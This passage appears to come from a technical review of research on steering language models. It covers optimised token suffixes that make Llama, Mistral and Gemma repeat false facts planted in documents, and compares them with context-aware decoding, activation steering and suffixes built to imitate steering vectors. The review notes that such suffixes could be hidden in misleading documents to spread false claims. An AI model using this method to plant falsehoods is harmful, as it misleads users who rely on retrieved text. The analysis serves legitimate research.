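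| Method | Reward | Drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | not reported |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Same vectors, no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Same vectors, penalty on length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |

The variance penalty cut drift by 71% and slightly increased the reward, perhaps because vectors that drift too far start to produce worse text, which leaves less to learn from in the next batch. The penalty on length kept the model very close to the original but did worse than best-of-256. It might have done better with a smaller weight, so this doesn't prove that the variance penalty is the right one.

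But a drift of 47.5 is large for a method called "minimally invasive". Picking the best of 256 ordinary answers can't make any answer more than 256 times as likely as before, so its divergence is at most $\log 256$, or about 5.5. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Entesari and colleagues measured drift on text written by the original model instead of the steered one. Still, a gap that large suggests that plain selection disturbs the model much less.

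The rewards also call for some caution because, on the open-ended prompts, the same reward model guided the search and graded the final answers, which Entesari and colleagues list as a limitation. Similarly, the unit tests that picked the best program in the programming test also produced its reported score. Best-of-N had the same advantage in both cases, so the comparison between methods is fair in that respect. But a method that optimises harder against a flawed measure will also look better when graded by that measure. Repetition and relevance stayed close to those of best-of-N, but neither measure would catch a fluent answer that is wrong.

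## An experiment on documents the model disbelieves

Scoring an answer is much easier when the target is a single word fixed in advance. Dinh Ho and colleagues built their experiment around such answers, using false passages such as one that credits the BBC with macOS. Given that passage, Llama replies that there must be a mistake and still answers "Apple", but with an optimised suffix it answers "BBC".

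A legitimate user would more often want the reverse, where the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date. False passages are easier to study because the two answers always differ and the researchers know both.

### Choosing passages that the models resist

The experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt contained one passage, the suffix and the question, with no system prompt, and the models used greedy decoding.

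The first set of passages, BaseFakepedia, comes from *A Glitch in the Matrix?* by Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023). They took facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, replaced each answer with a false one, and had a language model write a paragraph asserting the false version throughout. One paragraph puts Paris in "the heart of Asia" and praises its Asian traditions. In the paper's multiple-choice test, Mistral 7B chose the passage's answer 90% of the time, while Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 Turbo each chose it 1% of the time. Telling the models to rely only on the passage raised the rate to 22% for Llama 2 7B and 28% for GPT-4 Turbo.

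The second set, CUB NQ, comes from *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods that change how models use documents. The set consists of real passages in which a substitute replaces the first mention of the answer, but the rest of the text still describes the original answer. For example, one passage begins with "autonomic motor neurons" and then lists three types of somatic motor neurons.

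Models often accept false passages without any intervention. Across about 5,900 BaseFakepedia items, the passage alone changed the answer 46% of the time on Llama, 54% on Mistral and 42% on Gemma. Dinh Ho and colleagues kept only items where the model did not give the passage's answer, with or without the passage, so the flip rate starts at zero for every model. They also removed defective passages, such as ones that debunk themselves. Each model has its own set of items, so the results are better for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models.

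### Reading the answers

Searching an answer for "BBC" would not work as a test, because a model that rejects the passage usually still names the BBC. On BaseFakepedia, such a check would have counted 98% of Llama's answers as successes even without a suffix. In one of these answers, the model makes up a luxury "Bentley iPad" developed by Bentley Motors, then says that Apple develops the standard iPad.

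Claude Opus 5 therefore read every answer in full. It counted an answer as a flip if it stated the planted fact, or attributed that fact to the document, without also denying it or giving the true fact.

One of the researchers relabelled 2,265 answers without seeing Claude's automatic verdicts. Agreement with Claude reached a kappa of 0.957, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but that figure covers only 642 answers, all produced with the best written instruction. No person checked the answers in the later experiments on altered passages, follow-up questions and repeated questions.

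### The suffix and its rivals

The simplest methods compared with the suffix were ten written instructions, each placed where the suffix would go. They ranged from "Only use the context to answer" to requests to treat the passage as fiction, and each also asked for a one-word answer. The other two methods, described below, work inside the model.

The table gives flip rates in percent. The first three columns are for BaseFakepedia and the last three for CUB NQ.

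| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Llama (CUB) | Mistral (CUB) | Gemma (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter x, twenty times | 8.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| Twenty random tokens | 29.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 14.0 |
| Worst instruction | 55.2 | 40.2 | 66.1 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| Best instruction | 96.0 | 68.9 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 11.7 | 18.5 | 5.0 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
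| Activation steering | 96.8 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 47.4 | 51.8 | 46.5 |
| Optimised suffix | 100 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 95.3 |
| Number of items | 248 | 254 | 180 | 152 | 56 | 129 |

Random tokens flip 29% of the Llama items on BaseFakepedia, so some of Llama's failures to follow the passage are easy to reverse. The optimised suffix flips far more items than random tokens do, and it outperforms the best instruction in five of the six columns.

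The comparison with instructions is unfair in both directions. Dinh Ho and colleagues picked the best instruction after seeing how all of them scored on the test items. Someone choosing in advance would probably do worse, especially since the rankings change between models. "Answer the question based on the context" came fifth on Llama and last on Gemma. But the suffix had a bigger advantage, because the program ran a separate search for every test item with the planted answer as its target, while each instruction had to work on every passage without naming the answer.

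The Mistral instruction score is also uncertain. It is 68.9% in the main results, but an appendix gives 96.1% for an instruction with the same one-word request. The reported p-value of 0.0006 is far larger than a gap of 74 items should produce. The lower score is probably right, because the best instruction scored about 67% in a separate test on Mistral.

On CUB NQ, much of the suffix's lead over the instruction comes from passages where the original answer still appears further down. For example, one passage calls Lady Macbeth the Thane of Lochaber but also mentions Banquo, and the model answers "Banquo" when prompted with the instruction. In passages where the original answer no longer appears, Llama scores 85.2% with its best instruction and 88.6% with the suffix, too small a difference to tell which is better. On Mistral and Gemma, the suffix keeps a large lead even in these passages.

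### Why context-aware decoding fails here

*Context-aware decoding* runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without, and boosts the tokens that the document makes more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, define the adjusted probability of a token $y$ as

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

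where $c$ is the document, $x$ the question and the text so far, and $\alpha$ the strength of the contrast. At $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary decoding. It more than tripled the share of correct answers for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, from 9.6% to 37.7%, on passages with a swapped answer.

Given such results, 5% to 19% on BaseFakepedia is surprisingly poor. Dinh Ho and colleagues even used the contrast strength that scored best on the test items, $\alpha = 2$. A likely reason is that the passage makes objections more likely as well as the planted answer. Take some invented probabilities for the first word of the reply, with $\alpha = 1$:

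| First word | Without passage | With passage | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple" | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| "BBC" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| "I'm" (as in "I'm afraid that's a mistake") | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.971 |

The contrast nearly eliminates "Apple", as intended, but it boosts the objection so much that "BBC" becomes less likely than before. The LLaMA models in the 2023 tests had no chat training, so they had probably never learned to correct a user in this way.

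The screening matters too, because it removes every passage that the model would follow anyway. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested context-aware decoding on a broader mix of passages with six models, including the same Llama and Mistral. The method still raised scores by 7.8 points on counterfactual passages, but it lowered them by 2.1 on ordinary ones, largely because the contrast also altered answers that the passage already supported. The paper's remedy is to generate an answer without the contrast first, keep it if it appears in the passage, and apply the contrast only to the remaining questions. This raised scores by 12.5 points on counterfactual passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones.

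Context-aware decoding does better on CUB NQ than on BaseFakepedia, but between a fifth and a quarter of its CUB NQ successes contain mangled text. Dinh Ho and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it gave the name only in corrupted form, such as "Kobe Russell" for Kobe Bryant.

### One direction for following the document

The activation-steering method comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They fine-tuned a copy of each model to obey instructions such as "ignore the context" and "only listen to the context". They then used gradient descent to find a single direction $u$, of length one, that carries this choice in one layer. To steer the model, the program replaces the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $u$ with a fixed amount $c$:

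$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

For Llama, this happens at layer 16, with $c = 6$ to follow the document and $c = -6$ to ignore it. The direction also works on the model before fine-tuning.

The published method comes with its own system prompt and instruction, which account for much of its score. On BaseFakepedia, the prompt and instruction alone reach 87.1% with Llama, 51.6% with Mistral and 90.0% with Gemma. Editing the activations adds 44 points with Mistral but only 10 with Llama and 8 with Gemma.

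Steering does much worse on CUB NQ, where the suffix leads by at least 40 points. Dinh Ho and colleagues reused the steering direction Minder and colleagues had found on BaseFakepedia, but ran the suffix search separately on each CUB NQ passage. The gap shows that this direction transfers badly to real text, and leaves open whether a direction fitted to such text would also do worse than a suffix.

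### What the suffix does with the passage

Because the search has access to the planted answer, the suffix itself might supply that answer to the model. To test this, Dinh Ho and colleagues kept each suffix fixed and changed the passage. In one version, they replaced every mention of the planted answer with a blank. In another, they replaced it with a new entity of the same type, such as Siemens for a company or Paraguay for a country. In a third, they deleted the passage. The table shows how often the model still gave the planted answer.

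| Passage | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.2% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Planted answer blanked out | 15.3% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Planted answer replaced | 2.4% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Deleted | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.0% |

(These suffixes come from a single search seed and score slightly lower than the ones in the main results.)

The suffix rarely produces the planted answer on its own. The 12% to 15% that remains after blanking may partly come from other clues in the passage, since the macOS text still describes a broadcaster.

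The replacement test gives more positive evidence. The passage names Siemens but the suffix was optimised for "BBC", so a model that follows the document should say Siemens. Llama gave the new entity 90.3% of the time, Mistral 73.6% and Gemma 59.4%. Without the suffix, they did so less than 8% of the time. When Gemma failed, it mostly went back to its own answer (27.2%).

So the suffix mostly makes the model take its answer from the passage, perhaps partly by keeping the reply short. The search target ends the model's turn right after the planted answer, before the model can object. Short replies also helped the written instructions. One free-form Gemma reply accepts that Yerevan is the capital of Munich and then points out that this is wrong in reality. Asking for a single word prevents that correction.

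The controls cover only the BaseFakepedia passages, so the suffix might work differently on real text. There is also some evidence that the suffix makes models trust the wrong passage. In another test, Dinh Ho and colleagues paired each question with a passage written for a different question. Llama still gave the fact planted in that passage 68% of the time, Mistral 36% and Gemma 34%. When asked who develops Microsoft SQL Server, for example, Gemma answered "Intel". This helps to show that the suffix doesn't contain the answer, but it would be a serious fault in a search tool that sometimes retrieves irrelevant text. Hagström and colleagues found the same trade-off in other methods. Those that helped models follow conflicting documents often made them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

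### Passages that are true

A suffix that improves the use of documents should not change correct answers. Dinh Ho and colleagues tested this on 26 true passages, using each model's universal suffix. Llama and Mistral each got all 26 right. Gemma got 16 right and printed fragments of the suffix instead of an answer on the other ten.

They attribute the fragments to an unstable string and say that Gemma produces them at the same rate on false passages. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's 90.8% flip rate on unseen false passages. Unless many of the broken outputs also contained the planted answer, at most 9.2% of outputs could be failures of any kind. Whatever the cause, ten broken answers out of 26 would make this suffix unusable for ordinary documents.

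The suffix could make little difference when a passage covered something the model had no prior belief about, because all three models accepted at least 94% of such passages without it. One exception was a passage about "Windows 13", which Mistral rejected until the suffix was added, apparently because the model had learned that no such product exists.

### One suffix for unseen passages

The universal suffixes trained on 20 passages allow a fairer comparison with instructions, because the search never saw the test passages.

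| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best instruction | 98.5% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Universal suffix | 96.9% | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| Unseen passages | 131 | 149 | 65 |

A good English instruction now does slightly better than the suffix on Llama, clearly better on Gemma, and worse on Mistral. Both methods again benefited somewhat from the test set, because Dinh Ho and colleagues used it to choose both the best instruction and the form of each model's target string. Activation steering, which also uses one setting for all passages, scored about the same as the universal suffix on Llama and 7 to 10 points higher on Gemma and Mistral, though it was tested on slightly different items.

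### Questions that follow from the planted fact

A model that has absorbed the claim that the BBC develops macOS should also be able to say which country the developer of macOS is based in, by combining the passage with what it already knows about the BBC. Dinh Ho and colleagues wrote 21 templates for such multi-hop questions and applied them to 20 passages per model. They kept a question only if the model knew the second fact (such as where the BBC is based), the passage did not contain the answer, and the true and planted facts led to different answers.

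For each passage, they compared a suffix optimised on the original question alone with one that also covered five or six multi-hop questions. The second search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = K\mathcal{L}_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss on the original question and $\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_K$ are the losses on the multi-hop ones. Multiplying $\mathcal{L}_0$ by $K$ gives the original question half of the total weight. Both suffixes then faced four or five further questions that neither search had used.

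| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best instruction | 55.1% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Suffix for one question | 16.3% | 41.1% | 76.5% |
| Suffix for several questions | 68.4% | 67.4% | 87.8% |
| Held-out questions | 98 | 95 | 98 |

On Llama, the one-question suffix works on only 16% of the new questions, even though it solves its own question almost perfectly, with an average loss of 0.002. The model gives the planted answer but doesn't draw the consequences. Adding related questions to the search raises the rate by 52 percentage points on Llama and 26 on Mistral. On Gemma, the one-question suffix already works on three-quarters of the new questions, which leaves much less room for improvement.

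In the macOS example, Gemma with the broader suffix says that the developer was founded in 1922, is based in the United Kingdom and uses Greenwich Mean Time, none of which is in the passage. But the suffix contains "Broadcasting", the answer to one of the training questions, and that word alone may steer the model towards the BBC. The tests with blanked and replaced answers used one-question suffixes, so they can't rule this out. Answers to the held-out questions almost never appeared in the suffixes.

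The lead over instructions is clear on Mistral and Gemma. On Llama it is 13 points, but the 95% interval runs from −5 to 30, which includes zero. All the passages were about where a place or organisation is, and other kinds of fact may be harder for a model to use.

### Asking the same question again

In the next test, the user repeats only the question in a second and a third message. The passage and the suffix remain visible in the first message. The rates below cover only items where both the suffix and the instruction worked the first time.

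| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, second time asked | 17.4% | 87.9% | 32.4% |
| Suffix, third time asked | 15.9% | 87.3% | 30.6% |
| Instruction, second time asked | 81.2% | 77.6% | 51.8% |
| Instruction, third time asked | 97.1% | 73.3% | 67.6% |

Llama usually retracts the planted answer, sometimes adding that its first statement was incorrect. An instruction's effect lasts much longer than the suffix's on Llama and somewhat longer on Gemma, so these models can stick to the passage. On Mistral, the suffix's effect lasts slightly longer.

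The search for these suffixes had scored only the first reply. Dinh Ho and colleagues therefore took items that had failed when the model was asked a second time and ran a new 150-step search that weighted the first and second replies equally. A control search of the same length scored only the first reply.

| Planted answer on the second asking | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: first reply only | 14.6% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
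| First and second replies | 95.8% | 76.3% | 96.0% |
| Previously failed items | 48 | 38 | 25 |

The control is needed because all these items had failed before, and some will recover in any new search, as half did on Mistral. On Llama and Gemma, most of the gain comes from including the second reply in the objective. The gain also holds when the question is asked a third time, which neither search covered, with success rates of 93.8% on Llama and 92.0% on Gemma. This is a small extension, since the third question is identical to the second.

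Together with the multi-hop results, this suggests that a suffix reliably affects only the kinds of question and the points in a conversation that its search included. Llama fits this pattern best. But Gemma handled many multi-hop questions without training on them, and Mistral kept its answer when asked again, so how well a suffix generalizes also depends on the model.

### Limits, and the risk of false claims

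The multi-hop and repeated-question results, like the universal suffixes, each come from a single search run. The repeated-question searches cover only 25 to 48 items per model. Gaps of 50 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones might be.

The prompts are also much simpler than those in a real product, which might place ten retrieved passages that disagree with each other below a long system prompt. A retrieval program could also split the document and separate the suffix from the claim. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test larger ones. The most important limitation for legitimate use is that every passage contradicting the model's beliefs was false, so the experiment did not test whether a suffix helps a model accept a correct passage over an outdated belief. The same mechanism might well apply in that case.

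A suffix could also help spread false claims. Someone with access to a model's weights could add one to a misleading document that other people then give to the same model. The suffix would look like gibberish, and on Llama the claim would often disappear when the user asked again. A filter that rejects improbable text is an obvious defence, but Dinh Ho and colleagues did not test any defences or try the suffixes on other models. False documents often don't need a suffix, since about half of the original passages changed the model's answer without one.

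Neither a suffix nor context-aware decoding can detect whether a document is correct. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive decoding on questions that the model could answer correctly on its own but that came with a wrong passage. Existing methods matched the correct answer less than 6% of the time. Before each token, the paper's own method compares how confident the model is with and without the passage, and favours the more confident prediction. This raised the rate to between 16% and 33%, so the model still repeated the false passage or gave another wrong answer most of the time.

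## Whether a suffix can replace a steering vector

If a text suffix could replace a steering vector, a developer would need access to the model's activations only while searching for the suffix. Akar tests this idea with ActGCG, a discrete token search whose target comes from a steering vector rather than a desired answer.

The claim is that, for a given steering vector, some input string produces nearly the same activations as adding the vector, and therefore the same behaviour. But a suffix can come close to the target activations and still fail to produce the behaviour, because the small remaining difference may be what affects it. A suffix can also produce the same behaviour through quite different activations, so one that makes a model answer in German has not necessarily reproduced the vector's effect on the activations.

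### Turning a vector into a search target

Akar's procedure for German has three stages:

1. Run German questions with German answers through the model, then their English counterparts, and record the activations at the second-to-last token. The average difference is the steering vector $v_\ell$. Akar computes one for each of four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B's 26).
2. Run an English test prompt without a suffix and add $\alpha v_\ell$ at the "filler" tokens, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. These are the chat-template tokens between the user's text and the reply. Record the resulting activations $t_{\ell,p}$ at each layer $\ell$ and filler position $p$.
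3. Search for a 20-token suffix $s$ that brings the prompt's own activations $a_{\ell,p}$ as close as possible to the recorded ones.

The search minimises the squared distance

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\rVert^2$$

where $x \,\|\, s$ is the prompt followed by the suffix. The filler tokens are a convenient place to compare activations because they are the same for every prompt. They also come after the suffix, so the suffix can affect them through attention. The loss contains no German words, and the search never looks at a reply.

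The vector might represent a user writing in German, since both the questions and the answers in the German examples are in German. Akar therefore built another vector from English questions with German or English answers. At a strength of 1, suffixes based on the two vectors did equally well on Gemma 2 2B (53%) and almost equally well on Qwen3 1.7B (80% and 83%).

### German answers with and without the vector

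The main comparison uses Gemma 2 2B, 30 English prompts and a strength of 2. A language-detection program checks whether each reply is in German, and Akar also rejects replies that merely repeat themselves.

| Method | German answers |
|---|---|
| Steering vector added at the filler tokens | 90.0% |
| Suffix that matches the steered activations | 86.7% |
| Suffix that matches only an angle, at the filler tokens | 53.3% |
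| Suffix that matches only an angle, at the last prompt token | 40.0% |
| Suffix that targets a fixed German opening | 36.7% |

The vector worked on 27 prompts and the matching suffix on 26. The two "angle" rows come from an earlier method called SSR, which aims for a chosen cosine similarity between the activations and the steering vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it specifies the target less completely than squared distance does.

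The matching suffixes did even better on the other three models (97% to 100%), but Akar measured the vector's own success rate only on Gemma 2 2B. The search therefore finds effective suffixes for those three models, but it is unclear whether they work as well as the vectors they imitate.

The samples are also small, so with 26 successes out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Most experiments used one random seed, and Akar chose the strength of 2 by comparing results on the same test prompts. The scoring also doesn't measure how well a German reply answers the question, so a suffix and a vector could get the same score even if one produces worse answers.

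Akar tested only one other behaviour, which was related to safety, and the equivalence was weaker there.

### What the restriction to real tokens costs

To see how much the vocabulary limits the search, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with 20 free vectors and trained them on the same loss. These soft suffixes got closer to the target activations than any text suffix did. The table shows how often each kind produced German.

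| Model | Strength | Text suffix | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At a strength of 1, the soft suffix beats the text suffix by 43 points on Gemma and 13 on Qwen. Doubling the strength nearly closes the gap on Gemma, probably because a text suffix gets only part of the way to its target, so a more distant target moves it further in the right direction.

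On Qwen at a strength of 2, the soft suffix did worse than the text suffix despite its lower loss, because the model often returned nothing. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong and pushed the activations to values the model can't turn into text. If so, the text suffix succeeded partly because it matched the target less well.

Rounding a soft suffix's vectors to the nearest tokens did not produce a working text suffix, because it cut the German rate to 0%.

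### Does the suffix work through the matched activations?

Gemma's soft suffixes beat the vector's 90% success rate, and the universal suffix that GPT-5.5 rewrote midway through the search reached 97% on new prompts, although Akar describes the vector's rate as a cap on what the suffix can achieve. With so few prompts, these results could be chance. Another reason to doubt the cap is that the suffix stays in the model's context, where every token of the reply can attend to it directly, while the vector affects the reply only through the filler tokens.

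An experiment in the opposite direction gives some idea of how much the filler tokens contribute. For each prompt, Akar measured how the finished suffix had changed the activations, removed the suffix, and added that change back as a steering vector. At its original strength, this vector produced German for 50% of the prompts, compared with 87% for the suffixes. Doubling its strength raised the rate to 63%. Averaging the changes over all 30 prompts worked better, producing German for 67% at the original strength and 80% at double strength.

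The 80% shows that a vector can reproduce much of the suffixes' effect, though Akar computed and tested the average on the same prompts. The 50% suggests that some of the effect works in another way, such as through direct attention to the suffix. This isn't proof, because the change added at layer 10 carries forward to layer 14, where the program adds another change, so the edited activations differ from the ones the suffix produced.

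Akar used the plain instruction "Please answer in German" as a starting text for the search but reports no success rate for the unmodified instruction. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether matching a vector achieves anything that the instruction alone would not.

The baseline matters even more for suffixes moved to another model. Akar took universal suffixes, each trained on 20 prompts, and gave them to related models with the same prompts:

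| Suffix found on | Tested on | German answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 1.1 2B | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 95% |

The 5% on Gemma 2 9B is one prompt out of 20. After the midway rewrite, the rate rose to 100% on 30 new prompts, whether GPT-5.5 or Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting. Gemma 2 9B's activations have a different number of dimensions, so the smaller model's steering vector can't be added to them. The rewritten suffix probably works there because it contains words about German that any Gemma model can follow. That would make it a useful prompt, but poor evidence that text can imitate a steering vector.

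### Prefixes did worse

A prefix can alter the activations of the prompt itself, which a suffix cannot, so one might expect it to imitate a vector better. Akar tried prefixes on Gemma 2 2B with two targets:

| Vector added at | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens only | 16.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Prompt and filler tokens | 23.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

Even the best prefix was 20 points behind the suffix, although a prefix can also influence the activations at the prompt tokens. Including those tokens in the target mostly hurt performance, perhaps because the search then has to find 20 tokens that produce the right activations at many more positions.

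### Why an exact match is almost impossible

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. They consider the squared distance between the steered activations and those of a candidate prompt. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has probability zero of landing on. They find weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context, so the probability that any of them matches is still zero.

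The proof covers vectors built from average differences, like Akar's, and extends to models after ordinary training. Someone could design a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

This doesn't contradict Akar, who needs only a near match. A random point on a ruler almost surely misses every millimetre mark, but it is never more than half a millimetre from one. A rough count suggests that prompts are not packed as densely as those marks. Each activation vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a grid with just two settings per number would have about $10^{1233}$ points, while there are only about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token suffixes. Suffixes therefore can't come close to every possible activation. Akar's targets may be easier to match than most because they are built from the activations of real text. Mishra and colleagues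 leave near matches to future work.

They also looked for matching prompts on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. A procedure that tries every vocabulary token at each position recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token on steered ones. This test assumes a prompt of the same length, so it gives little evidence about adding a suffix. They then put up to 64 examples of the wanted behaviour before the prompt. With many examples the behaviour did appear, but the activations moved further from the steered ones, so on these models similar behaviour came from different activations.

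Their setup is harder for a suffix to imitate than Akar's in one important way. They add the vector at every token, including those of the user's prompt, which a suffix can't affect. Akar adds it only at the few tokens between the suffix and the reply.

### From written instructions to vectors

Other researchers have tried the reverse, turning prompts into vectors. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compared activations for the same request with and without an instruction, such as to produce valid JSON or answer in German. They averaged the differences and added the result at one layer, at every token. Across four models with up to 9 billion parameters, the vectors raised the share of replies that followed an instruction left out of the prompt from about 10% to about 30%. Writing the instruction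 in the prompt, without a vector, gave a share of 60% to 90%. The vectors carry some of the instruction's meaning, since the one for German raises the probability of German words like "die" and "im", but they lose much of its effect.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer an explanation in *Steer Like the LLM*. They measured how much an instruction changes the activations at each token of a reply, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. The large changes tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could continue in different ways. A vector added with the same strength at every token doesn't follow this pattern, so they trained a small function that sets the strength at each token from the activation there.

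On Gemma 2 2B, written instructions about format and language succeeded 66.8% of the time. A trained vector of constant strength at one layer succeeded 10.7% of the time, no better than no steering. Letting the strength vary raised this to 54.9% at one layer and 68.7% across all layers. The all-layer version was trained only to make the right text likely. The same design trained to match the instruction's activations scored 61.2%, so imitating the instruction more closely was slightly less effective. For some instructions, training barely reduced the mismatch in activations, which suggests that no single direction per layer can capture them.

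Heyman and Vandeputte also compared differently worded instructions that ask for the same personality trait. From layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards, their best imitation of an instruction's activations was closer to the original than the activations from another wording were. Prompts that mean the same thing don't produce closely matching activations, so the same behaviour can hardly require a close match.

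*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt and steering vectors as two ways to change how strongly a model "believes" that a concept applies. On Llama 3.1 8B, the wanted behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grows, and adding a steering vector shifts that curve. A formula based on this pattern predicts behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. This is evidence that prompts and vectors can substitute for each other in their effect on behaviour, which doesn't require them to produce the same activations.

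### One attention head, and steering that stops early

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove an exact equivalence, but only for a single attention calculation. Suppose an added prompt token has unnormalised attention weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$, and the last existing token has $a_n$ and $v_n$. Steering the existing token gives the same output as adding the new one if its weight and value become

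$$a_n' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v_n' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

For example, if the weights are 3 and 1, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value made of three parts $v_n$ to one part $v_p$. One vector can make both changes if some direction affects the token's weight but not its value.

The match holds for one query and for others that differ from it only in certain directions. Outside that set, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, errors also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the equivalence extends to a whole model or to free generation. Their theorem gives a vector for a given prompt, whereas Akar needs a prompt for a given vector, which is harder to find because text offers fewer choices.

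Their experiments on brief steering are more relevant to Akar's results. People often add steering vectors at every generated token, but Akar's suffixes imitate a vector that acts only before the reply. Zhu and Zhu compared the two schedules on five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering for one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general ability. It even influenced the format of a final answer after long reasoning. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors for use only on prompt tokens.

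Imitating a brief intervention may therefore be enough for many purposes, although steering throughout generation sometimes gave stronger control. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the effect lasts because of the altered activations or because of the text the model has already written. For German, the text is a likely cause, so a suffix may need to imitate the vector only well enough to get the first few words right.

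## What a suffix cannot do to a frozen model

Twenty added tokens can make a model answer in German, provided that it already knows German. Cases like this suggest a general rule. Added tokens can *draw out* an ability, which means getting the model to do something its weights already make possible, but they can't *install* an ability that the weights lack. The argument for this rule has four premises:

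1. While the weights stay fixed, added tokens can influence other positions only through attention.
2. In any one attention head, added tokens take attention away from the existing tokens and mix in values of their own. They can't change the proportions in which the existing tokens share what remains.
3. Some tasks require different proportions from the ones the model learned.
4. The altered outputs that reach later layers don't make up for this.

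The first premise follows from the design of the model, and the second follows from algebra. The third and fourth are claims about particular tasks and models, and most of the objections concern the fourth.

### One added token in one attention head

Take a position that comes after the added token, and let $s_j$ be the score that its query gives to existing token $j$ before the softmax. Without the addition, the attention weights are $\alpha_j = e^{s_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{s_m}$ over all existing tokens $m$. An added token with score $s_a$ and value $v_a$ puts one more term in the denominator. Its own share of the attention is

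$$\lambda = \frac{e^{s_a}}{Z + e^{s_a}}$$

and the share of each existing token becomes

$$\alpha_j' = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^{s_a}} = (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_j$$

Every existing weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. Adding up the values gives the same mixing formula as in the comparison of prefixes and suffixes:

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\, v_a$$

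Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and an added token takes a share $\lambda = 0.5$ of the attention. The weights become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The first token still gets four times as much attention as the second, whichever token is added.

Fine-tuning can change the ratio between two tokens' attention weights, because it can change the query and key matrices that determine the attention scores. Suppose the two attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If fine-tuning raises the second token's score by 2.77 relative to the first, its relative weight grows 16-fold and the two attention weights become 0.2 and 0.8.

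An added token can imitate this swap on one input but not on the next. Let each value be a single number, and say that the two tokens carry 10 and 0. The original head outputs 8, and a head with swapped weights would output 2. An added token with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a value of −4 also gives 2. Now exchange the contents of the two tokens, with the scores unchanged:

| Values of the two tokens | Original head | With the added token | With changed weights |
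|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 10 | 2 | −1 | 8 |

The added token pushes the output towards the same value whatever the text contains, so it gets the second case wrong.

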